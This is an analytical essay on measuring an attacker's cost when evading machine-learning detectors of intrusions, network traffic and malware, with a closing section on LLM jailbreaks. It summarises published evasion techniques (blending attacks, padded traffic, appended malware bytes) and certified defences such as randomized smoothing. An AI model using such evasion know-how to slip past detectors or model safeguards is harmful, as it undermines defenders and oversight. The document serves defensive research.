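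The intruder's control can also change partway through a sequence. Huang and colleagues note that attackers can change some features freely and others not at all. An intruder who takes over a running program can choose its calls only from that moment on. He can insert an A after that point with almost no effort, but he can't insert one among the calls the program has already made.

A researcher could make the weight of each edit depend on its position or on the calls before it. But setting those weights requires knowing what the program has done so far and when the intruder took control. The researcher would then be modelling the program and the attack, and using edit distance mainly to add up the results.

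No fixed set of edit costs can account for calls whose order doesn't matter. Suppose an attack needs two preparations, B and D, before C, in either order. The sequences B D C and D B C work equally well, so the intruder can swap B and D with no extra effort. But insertions, deletions and substitutions never change the order of the calls they leave alone, so turning one sequence into the other requires deleting or replacing at least one of B and D, even if the same call is then inserted elsewhere.

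In a weighted edit distance, deleting B must have a high weight because the attack fails without it, and so must replacing B with a call that does a different job. The same goes for D. Every series of edits that swaps B and D therefore has a high total weight, although the swap takes the intruder no effort. If the researcher lowers the weights to give the swap a low total, removing a call that the attack needs also gets a low weight.

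He can add a swap as a fourth edit and give it zero cost for B and D, but he would have to forbid it for B and C, whose order matters. A table of swap costs for each pair of calls could handle this attack, but someone has to understand the exploit to fill it in, and the order of the same calls may matter in another exploit.

Fixed edit weights also fail when two changes work only together. Suppose a different exploit uses D and E in place of B and C, and mixing the two exploits doesn't work. Replacing only B gives D C, and replacing only C gives B E. Both fail, so each replacement must have a high weight. A weighted edit distance adds the two weights and ranks D E as the hardest of the three sequences to produce, but an intruder who already has the second exploit can use it with almost no extra effort.

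One way around this is to measure from every exploit the intruder has and take the cheapest result:

A(x) = min over j of ( s_j + w(x_j, x) )

Here x_j is the sequence for exploit j, s_j is the cost of obtaining that exploit, and w is the weighted edit distance from x_j to x. This gives D E a low cost if the second exploit is cheap to obtain. But the researcher has to know which exploits the intruder has, and an exploit missing from the researcher's list may pass the detector.

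The formula also makes the search theorems harder to apply. The sequences within a given cost now form several groups, one around each exploit within that cost. Even if a feature map turned the sequences into vectors, moving away from one exploit could bring the intruder closer to another, and his cost would fall again, which would invalidate the binary search.

Each repair to edit distance uses more knowledge of which changes keep the attack working, such as which calls are harmless, which can be reordered and which must change together. A researcher who knows this can define the cost from the intruder's permitted actions, and has less reason to start from edit distance.

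### A distance that serves the defender

Distances between system-call sequences can still be useful for detecting intrusions. Gao, Reiter and Song's behavioral distance lets a defender compare how replicas of a program respond to the same input. If the replicas behave very differently, one of them may be under attack.

Behavioral distance compares how two programs respond to the same input, while A(x) compares an attack with the one the intruder would prefer to send. Behavioral distance helps determine which inputs raise an alarm, so it is part of the detector. An intruder might have to keep this distance small to avoid an alarm, but its size doesn't measure the cost to him of doing so.

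The defender can also check more easily whether a distance suits his purpose, by running the replicas on ordinary inputs and seeing whether the distance stays small. The same runs can't validate an attacker's cost function, because they don't show how hard it would be for an intruder to change his attack or which changes would make it fail.

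## Why do norms on traffic features give the wrong cost for network attacks?

A network intrusion detector that uses machine learning typically gives its classifier a list of numbers that summarise the traffic between computers. The attacker controls only the packets, and the numbers depend on the packets in ways that an ℓp distance ignores. An ℓp distance can therefore give the wrong cost, even though a researcher can compute it without comparing sequences and the query theorems seem to apply, since they cover vectors of real numbers.

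### How packets become features

A packet is a small block of data with a header, which holds details such as the sender's address, and a payload, which holds the content. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes how detectors usually extract features from packets. The features describe either single packets or flows, which are sets of packets from the same connection. The detector measures sizes, counts and times, then computes statistics such as means and variances, often within a time window. Many detectors ignore the payload, because reading it is slow and encryption can make it impossible. These detectors are mostly designed to find attacks that rely on volume or repetition, such as floods, scans and password guessing.

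Suppose a toy detector uses five features of each flow: duration, number of packets, total bytes, mean packet size and mean gap between packets. The base attack sends 10 packets of 100 bytes, one second apart. Its features are 9 seconds, 10 packets, 1,000 bytes, 100 bytes and 1 second.

Total bytes equal the number of packets times the mean packet size, and duration equals the mean gap between packets times one less than the number of packets. Because of these two equations, the attacker can freely choose at most three of the five values.

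Raising the mean packet size to 101 bytes while keeping the other features fixed is an ℓ2 step of only 1, but no traffic can produce it, because 10 packets with a mean size of 101 bytes contain 1,010 bytes, not 1,000. Changing any one of the five features alone breaks at least one equation. The multi-line search of Nelson and colleagues starts from the base attack and changes one feature at a time, so no traffic could produce any of the ten queries in a round.

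The set of possible flows isn't convex. One flow might have 10 packets with a mean size of 100 bytes, totaling 1,000 bytes, and another might have 20 packets with a mean size of 200 bytes, totaling 4,000. The midpoint of their feature vectors has 15 packets, a mean size of 150 bytes and a total of 2,500 bytes, but 15 packets with that mean size contain only 2,250 bytes.

Researchers can write such dependencies between features as explicit constraints. *MANDA*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, gives each feature a range, defines functions from one feature to the features that depend on it, and separates functional features from the rest. These constraints exclude many impossible vectors, but the attacker still has to find packets that produce the chosen vector, and Han and colleagues point out that feature extraction is not invertible.

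### The nearest attack depends on the units

The attacker in the toy example has two easy ways to change his traffic. He can wait two seconds between packets instead of one, which lengthens the flow from 9 seconds to 18. Or he can put a 100-byte packet into each of the nine gaps, which adds 900 bytes without changing the duration. The table gives the ℓ2 distance between the base attack and each changed version.

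| Units for time and size | Waiting longer | Sending nine more packets |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds and bytes | 9.06 | 900 |
| Milliseconds and bytes | 9,055 | 1,030 |
| Seconds and kilobytes | 9.055 | 9.059 |

In seconds and bytes, waiting looks like a change about a hundred times smaller than sending more packets. If the defender switches to milliseconds, sending more packets looks like the smaller change, by a factor of almost nine. With kilobytes instead of bytes, the two are practically equal. The attacker's situation is the same in every row. If he isn't in a hurry he will probably wait, and if he has to finish within ten seconds he will send more packets.

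The usual fix is to rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1 over its range in the training data. This removes the units, but the distance now depends on which traffic the defender recorded. Suppose every range starts at zero, and the maximums are 90 seconds for duration, 100 for packets, 10,000 for total bytes, 1,000 for mean size and 10 seconds for the mean gap. Waiting then changes the traffic by a distance of 0.141, slightly more than the 0.137 for sending more packets.

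If the defender adds one harmless flow to the training data, with 100 packets of 100 bytes spread over 900 seconds, the range for duration becomes ten times as wide and the other ranges stay the same. The distance for waiting falls to 0.100, so waiting is now the nearer of the two, although nothing has changed for the attacker.

The choice of features also affects the distance. Suppose the defender goes back to the first set of ranges and adds the longest and shortest gaps in the flow as features, each with a range of 10 seconds. Waiting longer changes both, so its distance rises from 0.141 to 0.2. The attacker still does the same thing, but the delay now counts four times in the norm.

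Rescaling a feature is equivalent to changing its weight in Nelson and colleagues' cost function. With an ℓ2 cost, dividing a feature by its range gives it a weight of one over the range squared. A researcher who gives rescaled features equal weights has therefore already weighted the original features, based on the defender's data instead of the attacker's circumstances.

### Do the constraints protect the detector?

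Excluding feature vectors that can't exist as traffic can only raise the MAC or leave it the same. If there are many such vectors, network detectors might be harder to evade than image classifiers, whose pixels an attacker can change one by one, but the MAC may not rise enough to matter.

*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and Papernot, 2020) compared attacks on image recognition with attacks on network intrusion detection, where constraints limit which features an attacker can change and how. The attacks achieved misclassification rates above 95% in the constrained domains, about the same as in the unconstrained ones. Evasion was still possible when the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features. This is good evidence that constraints alone don't make a detector robust, but a misclassification rate doesn't measure how many packets or how much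 time the successful attacks would need.

*MANDA* also reports that Apruzzese and colleagues studied realistic attacks on detectors of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and found the attacks effective against every classifier they explored. However, realism varies between studies. Han and colleagues say that a 2019 study by Apruzzese, Colajanni and Marchetti randomly modified features, and they group it with attacks that assume direct control of the feature vector.

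### Blending into normal traffic

Some detectors do read the payload. PAYL, for example, compares the frequency of each byte value, or each pair of neighbouring bytes, in a packet with its frequency in normal traffic. An attacker can evade such a detector with a polymorphic blending attack, which changes the attack's form so that its statistics match those of normal traffic.

Suppose normal packets contain 60% a's and 40% b's, and the attack contains nine a's and one b. Adding five b's as filler gives nine a's and six b's, which is the normal mixture. The padded attack is at distance zero from the normal profile, although it is five edits from the base attack. A detector that counts adjacent pairs is harder to match, because the filler also has to produce the right pairs.

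Prahlad Fogla and Wenke Lee published a paper on formal reasoning about such attacks in 2006. Fogla's 2007 thesis, *Improving the Efficiency and Robustness of Intrusion Detection Systems*, which Lee supervised, models anomaly detectors as finite automata, some of them probabilistic. In this framework, an attack includes the encrypted code that does the damage, the code that decrypts it, and padding. The attacker must construct these parts so that the whole attack blends into normal traffic.

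Fogla shows that generating an optimal blending attack is NP-hard for the detectors he analyses, by building detectors from known hard problems. One construction uses the Hamiltonian graph problem, which is to find a route that visits every point exactly once, and others use logic puzzles like the one behind the hardness result for tree ensembles. Another turns the problem of finding one network of points inside another into one of matching pairs of bytes.

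This hardness concerns computation, not queries, and applies even when the attacker has a profile of normal traffic. In practice it does little to protect the defender, because the attacker only needs a disguise that stays below the alarm threshold. Fogla proposes approximation algorithms and applies them to attacks encoded by substituting bytes or by combining bytes with a key. His experiments with PAYL show that blending attacks are feasible.

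The attacker may have to learn the profile first. Fogla measures how many packets the attacker must observe before the estimate of the profile stabilizes. Ali, Ashfaq and colleagues (2015) argue in *Towards a science of anomaly detection system evasion* that an attacker who monitors a network can always estimate something about its anomaly detectors, and that such estimates can make the detectors useless.

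The distance from normal traffic in these experiments, like the behavioral distance between replicas, is part of the detector and doesn't measure the attacker's cost. Fogla's results also include numbers much closer to a cost, such as how many packets the attack needs to evade PAYL at a given alarm threshold.

### Measuring the cost in packets and seconds

Han and colleagues change the traffic itself. They define the attacker's problem as finding traffic that a substitute detector classifies as normal and that stays close to the original, using only changes that preserve the attack. They list the distance between the original and modified traffic among the difficulties, calling it "hard-to-define".

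Their solution first uses a neural network to generate a feature vector that looks normal and is close to the attack's own features. This vector need not correspond to any real traffic. A search algorithm then tries combinations of permitted changes to the traffic and keeps the one whose features come closest to that vector. It can add new packets and change the timing of the original packets, but it can't delete or reorder the original packets.

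The attacker's budget limits added packets and total time rather than a distance. The smaller budget allows up to 20% more packets than the original traffic and up to twice its duration. The larger one allows up to 50% more packets and up to five times the duration.

The main target was Kitsune, a detector that learns only from normal traffic and flags packets whose features it reconstructs poorly. Three kinds of attack traffic came from Kitsune's dataset, and three from CIC-IDS2017, a collection recorded on a large test network. Han and colleagues replayed the traffic to check that the attacks still worked. The evasion rates in the table are the share of previously detected malicious traffic that escaped detection when the attacker had the larger budget and knew the detector's features.

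| Attack | Evasion rate | Measured effect of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet scan for devices | 99.4% | 0.8 seconds became 2.4, and the scan found the same 8 devices |
| Fuzzing (sending odd inputs to find flaws) | 98.7% | 3.8 seconds became 2.9 |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 6.6 seconds became 26.9, and the scan found the same 3 open ports |
| SSDP flood | 78.5% | bandwidth fell by 39% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 2.8 seconds became 11.3, with the same 60 attempts |
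| Distributed flood | 55.9% | bandwidth fell from 107 to 68 megabits per second |

These figures show why no single weight for time can suit every attack. A port scan that takes 27 seconds instead of 7 still finds every open port, and the delay may not matter to the attacker. A flood is meant to overwhelm its target, so losing more than a third of its bandwidth makes it less useful to the attacker. The fuzzing traffic finished sooner than the original. A distance is never negative, so it can't represent a change that saves the attacker time.

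Budgets in packets and seconds also let researchers compare detectors that use different features. Han and colleagues tested the botnet traffic against Kitsune's classifier with two sets of features, giving the attacker the same budgets both times. With Kitsune's packet-based features, 99.4% of the traffic evaded detection, but with flow-based features only 38.9% did. ℓ2 distances in the two feature spaces could not be compared this way, because the spaces contain different quantities on different scales.

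The same problem appears when a defender removes features. Han and colleagues found that deleting the most vulnerable fifth of Kitsune's features cut the evasion rate by more than half in most cases. Deleting a feature never increases the ℓ2 distance between two flows and usually reduces it. A researcher who compared these distances before and after the deletion could easily conclude that evasion had become easier, although it had become harder.

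An attacker can evade a detector without knowing which features it uses. When the attacker knew none of them and relied on common traffic statistics, 83% of the botnet traffic still evaded Kitsune, as did 36% of the port scan and 33% of the distributed flood. The attacker's cost is in packets and seconds whether or not he knows the features, and if he doesn't, he can't compute a distance in the detector's feature space.

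*MANDA* cites another study that measures changes to traffic by the bandwidth they add. The changes in that study added only 10% to the bandwidth and reduced the accuracy of website fingerprinting by 90%. Website fingerprinting tries to identify the sites a person visits from their encrypted traffic.

### Evidence that the distance isn't worthless

Han and colleagues also provide the best argument for using feature distance. They took 10,000 feature vectors from the botnet traffic and chose ten random targets for each, at ℓ2 distances between 100 and 1,000. They then altered the traffic to approach each target, without a budget. The correlation between distance and overhead was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

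This strong correlation justifies using the distance to guide a search. Targets close to the attack's own features made the search more effective, usually by 10 to 20%, and by over 90% for fuzzing.

But the experiment can't show that the distance measures the attacker's cost in general. It covers one kind of traffic and one set of features. It also keeps only the cases in which the altered traffic covered more than 70% of the distance to its target, so it excludes nearby targets that no traffic can reach, such as the toy flow with a mean packet size of 101 bytes. It defines overhead as the sum of the relative increases in time and volume, so doubling the time counts the same as doubling the volume. That weighting may be reasonable for some attackers, but not for someone running a slow scan or a flood.

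### What a BARS radius guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no input within a stated region changes the detector's decision. The proof remains valid if the region includes vectors that real traffic cannot produce, because it also covers those that real traffic can. Han and colleagues considered such proofs too computationally demanding for practical systems, but randomized smoothing requires far less computation.

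Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input thousands of times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, one can prove that it stays the most common throughout a region around the input. With standard Gaussian noise, a label that wins at least 84% of the time gives an ℓ2 radius of about 1, and one that wins 97.7% of the time gives about 2. (In practice the share is an estimate, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.)

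Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, argue that equal noise suits images, where every feature is a pixel, but not traffic, where one feature is a time and another a number of packets. They give each feature its own noise scale w_i. In the simpler of their two versions, with Gaussian noise, the detector's decision is safe from any combination of changes δ_i that satisfies

Σ (δ_i / w_i)² ≤ r²

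where r is the radius that standard noise would give for the same winning share. The region is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, which extends a distance of w_i·r along feature i.

A training procedure chooses the scales by pushing the noisy copies towards the detector's decision boundary. It reduces the noise where too many copies receive the wrong label and increases it where the detector tolerates more. A second procedure adjusts the overall amount of noise to maximize the average radius. This fits the region to the shape of the detector without using the attacker's costs. A long radius for a feature therefore means that the detector is insensitive to it, even if the attacker could change it very easily.

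The individual radii also don't hold when features change together, and an attacker who waits longer always changes both the duration and the mean gap. Suppose the toy detector has a scale of 0.15 for duration and 0.12 for the mean gap, with r = 1. Under the first set of ranges, doubling every gap changes both features by 0.1, which is less than either radius. But (0.1/0.15)² + (0.1/0.12)² is about 1.14, so the change is outside the region and might evade the detector.

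Wang and colleagues compare methods by their mean radius over all features, averaged over the test data. For botnet traffic under ACID, a classifier of malicious traffic, BARS raised this figure from 0.34 with ordinary smoothing to 0.51. BARS also gave the highest average radius for all three detectors they tested. But a larger mean radius doesn't always give more protection. With two features, an ellipse with radii of 0.9 and 0.1 has a mean radius of 0.5, which is larger than that of a circle of radius 0.4. But the circle has the larger area, and it covers a change of 0.2 in the second feature, which the ellipse doesn't.

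An attacker would have to convert a radius back into traffic to interpret it. BARS works with features scaled from 0 to 1. For one kind of flood, the mean radius under ACID was 0.186, but the radius for the longest gap between packets was only 0.094. If the longest gap in the data were 100 seconds, the certificate would cover changes of up to 9.4 seconds, provided that no other feature changed. An attacker who can wait an extra 10 seconds can leave the certified region with almost no effort. The detector may still catch the attack, because the certificate doesn't cover inputs outside that region.

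Wang and colleagues certify Kitsune only on traffic it labels normal, on the grounds that attack traffic is usually far from the decision boundary. Their average radii for Kitsune, 0.42 and 1.31 on two datasets, therefore show how much normal traffic can vary without causing a false alarm. The certificates don't address evasion, because an evader starts from traffic that Kitsune flags.

BARS's own evasion tests also work in feature space and limit how much each scaled feature can change. The method doesn't extend to sequence data such as logs, so it can't be applied directly to the system-call detectors in the previous section.

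*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases its smoothing noise on three changes an attacker can make to the traffic itself: padding packets, delaying them and inserting dummy packets. Its certificates cover combinations of these changes. In tests on six traffic-analysis models and two datasets, against three kinds of attack, the paper reports much stronger guarantees than earlier methods. A region defined by padding, delays and insertions is far easier to relate to an attacker's budget than a mean radius over scaled features, although a one-second delay may still hinder a flooder much more than a scanner.

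The problem also affects detectors built on large language models. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (July 2026) described the robustness of these detectors to feasible changes in traffic as "largely empirical" and proposed a certified defence that restricts where it adds Gaussian noise.

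## Is edit distance any better for malware files or language-model prompts?

Malware is the strongest case for edit distance. A program file is a sequence of bytes whose length can vary, and published attacks on malware detectors insert and replace bytes. Norms suit such files badly because inserting one byte at the front moves every later byte by one place. A position-by-position comparison may then show almost every byte as changed, while the edit distance is 1.

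Edit distance also comes with a proof for malware. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, certified that a detector's verdict on a file stays the same within a stated number of byte edits. (This is not the Huang of *Adversarial Machine Learning*.)

### Certifying by deletion

RS-Del is a form of randomized smoothing, like BARS, but it deletes bytes at random instead of adding noise. The underlying detector is MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes. Huang and colleagues first train it on files with most of their bytes missing. To check a new file, the smoothed detector then goes through four steps:

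1. It makes 1,000 copies of the file and deletes each byte of each copy independently with a fixed probability p, such as 99.5%.
2. It runs MalConv on every shortened copy and takes the majority verdict.
3. It makes 4,000 more copies to find a lower bound on that verdict's true share of the votes, with 95% confidence.
4. It converts this share into a certified radius.

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, each copy of a one-million-byte file keeps only about 5,000 bytes. But the 1,000 copies delete different bytes, so together they contain about 99% of the file.

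The last step is easiest to follow for substitutions. Suppose the attacker replaces r bytes. With probability p^r, the random deletion removes all r of them, and the shortened copy is then one that the original file could have produced with the same deletions. The attacker can influence only the other copies, so he can lower the winning share μ by at most 1 − p^r. The verdict holds as long as μ − (1 − p^r) is at least one half, which gives

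r = ⌊ log(1.5 − μ) / log p ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.995, a unanimous vote certifies 138 bytes, a 90% vote 101 and a 75% vote 57. Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even though the smoothing only ever deletes. Testing every file within 128 edits one by one would take more than 10^308 queries.

On Sleipnir2, a collection of harmless and malicious Windows programs, the detector deleted 99.5% of bytes and classified 91% of the test files correctly with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. Its accuracy regardless of certified radius was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for MalConv without smoothing.

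The median radius was 137 bytes, one below the maximum the formula allows at this deletion rate, so a more confident detector would hardly increase it. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median to 688 but cut accuracy to 83.7%. The trade-off was worse on VTFeed, a dataset from the commercial service VirusTotal, where the median radius was 68 bytes and accuracy was 86.9%. The ordinary detector again reached 98.9%.

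For evasion, only the radius around malicious files matters, and the defender can extend it by lowering the share of votes needed to flag a file. If the detector flags a file when just 5% of the copies look malicious, the median radius on Sleipnir2 rises to 578 bytes for malware and falls to 10 for harmless files. Huang and colleagues kept false alarms at 0.5% by adjusting MalConv's own threshold.

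### How large are real attacks?

The table compares five published attacks on this kind of detector. Each pair of success rates gives the result on Sleipnir2 first, then VTFeed. In the attacks that move code and fill unused space, the attacker knew the model's internals.

| What the attack does | Median edit distance | Success against MalConv | Success against RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters header fields that don't affect the program | 17 bytes | 0.6%, 1.0% | 0%, 0% |
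| Alters an obsolete part of the header | 58 bytes | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Moves pieces of code elsewhere in the file | 17,200 bytes | 74%, 94% | 57%, 75% |
| Fills unused space | 34,700 bytes | 58%, 96% | 85%, 44% |
| Appends sections of harmless programs | 2.1 million bytes | 99%, 76% | 54%, 100% |

Only the two header attacks changed a median of fewer than 128 bytes, and they evaded the undefended detector at most 1% of the time. The three attacks that worked changed between about 130 and 16,000 times as many bytes as the 128-byte radius covers. Even the 578-byte radius is about 30 times too small for the attack that moves code. In this comparison, the certificate mostly protects against attacks that rarely succeeded without it.

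The success rates in the last column were measured and don't follow from the certificate. In these tests RS-Del deleted 97% of bytes, which limits the radius to 22. It made most attacks less successful, but it made filling unused space more successful on Sleipnir2 and appending more successful on VTFeed. Huang and colleagues suspect that these two attacks add or change so much that the new content outweighs the signs of malice, much as a spammer's extra words do.

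They ran a set of rules for YARA, a tool that searches files for known patterns, on a sample from VTFeed, and fewer than 128 bytes were enough to trigger 83% of the matches. Someone who edited those bytes could escape most of the rules. This is good evidence that small edits can evade hand-written rules, but the attacks that defeated MalConv used much larger edits.

### What does a byte cost?

A Windows program begins with a header that the operating system uses to find each part of the file. The system doesn't run bytes at the end of the file that no part of the program uses, so an attacker can append a million of them with little more effort than copying a file, and the program will still work.

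Changing an instruction, by contrast, can break the program with a single edit. In an example from the RS-Del paper, the bytes 131, 236 and 92 form one instruction, which reserves 92 bytes of memory for the program's working data. If the attacker replaces the 92 with a 4, the program may overwrite its own data and crash. The attacker would much rather make the million edits than this one, as with the harmless system calls in the toy intrusion.

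Giving appended bytes a weight of zero would describe his costs better, but the certificate would then have to hold for any number of them. RS-Del can't provide this, because the chance of deleting every added byte falls towards zero as their number grows. Even if the attacker can only insert, a unanimous vote still certifies just 138 bytes at the 99.5% rate. (Detectors that ignore added content by design avoid the problem.)

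Huang and colleagues also used a disassembler to recover a program's instructions from its bytes, then treated each instruction as a single unit for both deletion and distance. The median radius was then 137 units, with an accuracy of 96.8%. Using whole instructions covers more bytes and leaves no instruction half deleted. But adding an instruction that never runs still counts as much as replacing one that the attack needs.

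*AdaptDel* (2025) lets the deletion rate depend on the input, for example on its length, and reports better trade-offs between accuracy and robustness than with a fixed rate. It still certifies robustness in edit distance, so it has the same problem with appended bytes.

### The case for edit distance

Huang and colleagues call edit distance "a reasonable proxy" for the cost of running attacks that repeatedly make small, local edits while keeping the program working. Each round takes computing time and adds edits, so the distance grows roughly with the number of rounds. An attacker who wants to finish quickly therefore has a reason to keep the distance small.

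This is a fair argument for comparing two runs of the same attack, but it gives little support for comparing different attacks, because the number of bytes changed per round varies so much. In tests by Huang and colleagues, all the attacks had the same limit of 200 rounds, yet the median distances ranged from 17 bytes to 2.1 million. They accept that attacks with millions of edits arguably fall outside their assumptions, and they call certification against thousands or millions of changed bytes an open challenge.

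Most files within 128 edits of a malicious program may not run, or may do no damage. Including them doesn't weaken the proof, just as including impossible traffic doesn't weaken a BARS certificate. Huang and colleagues add that it is difficult to specify which files have the same function as the original.

A certificate that covers edits of up to 128 bytes excludes every working malware file with 129 appended bytes, even though an attacker could use one. David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, argued more generally in a 2017 talk that attackers don't have to keep their changes small in any particular metric space, and that large changes may preserve the malicious behaviour.

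A certified radius is also hard to read as an attacker's cost because the certified verdict may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate guarantees only that the verdict is stable. If an attacker has already disguised a malicious file and the detector labels it harmless, the file can still receive a certificate. The radius is then a lower bound on how much the file would have to change for the detector to catch it.

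They also argue that attackers who can see certificates can use them to guide their search, and conclude that a certificate doesn't measure the effort an attack requires. Later in the same paper, they call the size of the certified region a reliable proxy for the attacker's cost, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. For malware, the appended bytes are a strong reason to prefer the earlier view.

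### Certificates for patches and appended blocks

Some researchers certify robustness to narrower kinds of change. A patch attack overwrites one continuous block of the file, and an append attack adds a block at the end. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) divides a file into chunks, classifies each chunk and combines the results by vote. It gives guarantees against patches and inserted content, and tests the method with three neural networks, including MalConv.

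A small example shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose a file of one million bytes is split into 100 chunks of 10,000 bytes, of which 70 are labeled malicious and 30 harmless, and the majority decides the verdict. Each chunk the attacker flips reduces the lead of 40 by two, so he has to flip 20 to force a tie. A contiguous patch of 180,000 bytes touches at most 19 chunks, so it can't change the verdict, whatever it contains and wherever the attacker puts it. Appending 39 chunks, or 390,000 bytes, can't change the verdict either, even if they are all labeled harmless.

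These sizes are thousands of times larger than RS-Del's radius, and the toy scheme uses no random sampling. But it guarantees nothing against 20 one-byte edits in 20 different chunks, a change well inside RS-Del's median radius. Which certificate covers more depends on whether the attacker's edits are close together or scattered.

For this reason, Huang and colleagues object to an early chunk-based method by Saha and colleagues. They say research on malware evasion doesn't widely assume patch attacks, and that many published attacks, including those that move code or fill unused space, readily break the assumption. This is a good objection to relying on patch certificates alone. An attacker who only appends material fits the assumption, but the toy scheme's limit of 390,000 bytes is well below the 2.1 million in the table.

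Other work restricts the attacker's changes in different ways. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) describes a 2023 defence that certifies against patch and append attacks by randomly hiding part of the input (random ablation). The paper's own method hides groups of related features or adds noise to them, to defend against metamorphic malware, which rewrites its code while keeping its function.

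### Images, where distance means "looks the same"

In research on images, a small ℓp distance between two pictures is supposed to guarantee that a person sees the same thing in both. The distance usually isn't meant to measure money or effort.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It isn't necessary because shifting or rotating a picture slightly can change nearly every pixel. In two examples they cite, pictures of a dog and a horse looked much the same after such a change, even though at least 3,010 of each picture's 3,072 colour values were different.

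To show that a small distance doesn't guarantee that two images look similar to people, Sharif and colleagues ran online studies with 399 participants. Some labelled ordinary images, some labelled images altered to fool a neural network, and some labelled images altered by a similar distance to fool people as well. When the researchers changed about 4% of the pixels in handwritten digits (around 31 of 784) to mislead people, participants chose the correct digit only 3% of the time. Changes of a size comparable to those in earlier work can therefore mislead people, but Sharif and colleagues stress that the earlier attacks may still have been imperceptible, since they weren't designed to fool people.

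Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, agree that ℓp is a poor proxy for human vision, but their main objection is that attackers seldom need an imperceptible change. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need one and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border to evade detection, because viewers who want to watch the match will put up with it, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

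A better measure of visual similarity could answer the objection from Sharif and colleagues, who discuss several candidates. It wouldn't help with the stop sign, because even a perfect measure of what people notice would assign a large distance to a change that takes the attacker one push.

Gilmer and colleagues also question the practice, common to most papers on small perturbations, of giving the attacker a random image and measuring how far he must move from it. A spammer who puts his advertisement in an image can draw the whole image from scratch, and a malware author can send any program that delivers the payload. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition has no payload to preserve, so he can show the camera anything that unlocks it.

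### Prompts without a base attack

Someone who writes to a language model has the same freedom as the phone thief. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that no meaningful bound exists on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its safeguards should prevent.

They argue that image attacks and jailbreaks differ in what counts as success. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is correct. Researchers therefore had to keep the altered image close to the original, and an ℓp bound was a rough way to do it. A jailbreak succeeds when the model produces harmful content. The model shouldn't do that for any input, so there is no original whose meaning the attacker must preserve.

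An attacker writing prompts may have no x^A, the base attack in evasion theory. If he has a particular question in mind, he could treat its plainest wording as x^A, but he usually has no reason to prefer that wording. Two prompts that get the same answer are worth the same to him even if they have no words in common. The cost of sending a prompt is therefore nearly constant, but the effort of finding one that works varies, and researchers can measure that effort in hours.

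Edit distance is also an unreliable measure of meaning in text. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". If a sentiment classifier has a certified radius of one word around the first sentence, it must give all three the same label, and at least one label will be wrong. Including too many files in the proof was harmless for malware, because a detector may as well flag a broken program, but here the extra inputs are ordinary sentences that need a different label.

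Defences against malicious prompts are harder to evaluate because there is no standard bound on the attacker's changes. Image researchers can compare defences by measuring accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 8/255 of its range. Rando and colleagues regard robustness within such a limit as necessary but not sufficient for security, and they value it because it allows comparisons. For prompts, a low attack success rate depends on which attacks the evaluators happened to try.

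A failed search for attacks is also weaker evidence of robustness for prompts than for images. On images, automated methods can follow the classifier's gradient and have consistently found stronger attacks than people. For language models, Rando and colleagues report that people still find worse failures than automated methods do. The same paper sees little hope of certified defences while researchers can't precisely define the attack space or the harm. This seems right for a guarantee against every harmful output, but it doesn't rule out proofs about narrower, exactly defined properties.

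Even if every prompt is allowed, an evaluator still has to decide which outputs count as successful attacks. Rando and colleagues mention a user who asks a model to repeat harmful text that he has just typed in. The user already had the text, so the prompt reveals no meaningful new weakness, even though the output is harmful. To exclude this case, an evaluator has to consider what the attacker gained from the answer, which the distance between two prompts doesn't measure.

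## Can a list of the attacker's possible actions replace the distance?

A researcher who knows which actions change an attack without breaking it can list them and assign a cost to each. The transformation cost of a version of the attack is then the lowest total cost of any series of actions that produces it. This avoids some of the errors of edit distance, because the researcher assigns costs to whole actions in context instead of single edits.

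Suppose an intruder's base attack is B C, where B prepares the damage and C does it. As before, A is harmless filler, and the detector raises an alarm if fewer than 100 calls separate B and C. This time the effect of B lasts only an instant, so C has to follow immediately. B′ does the same job as B but has a lasting effect, and the detector treats the two calls alike.

The intruder needs 2 hours to replace B with B′, and 1 more hour to put 100 A's between B′ and C. Building this padded version directly from B C would take him 5 hours. He could also switch to another exploit, E F, in 15 hours, or spend 40 hours finding out how to use a different call, D, in place of C.

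| Version | Verdict | Edit distance from B C | Cheapest series of actions | Cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B C | attack | 0 | none | 0 |
| B′ C | attack | 1 | replace B | 2 |
| B′, 100 A's, C | normal | 101 | replace B, then add filler | 3 |
| E F | normal | 2 | switch exploits | 15 |
| B D | normal | 1 | find a replacement for C | 40 |

B D is the easiest way to evade the detector when measured by edit distance, but the hardest when measured in hours. The MAC in hours is 3, and the version that achieves it is 101 edits away.

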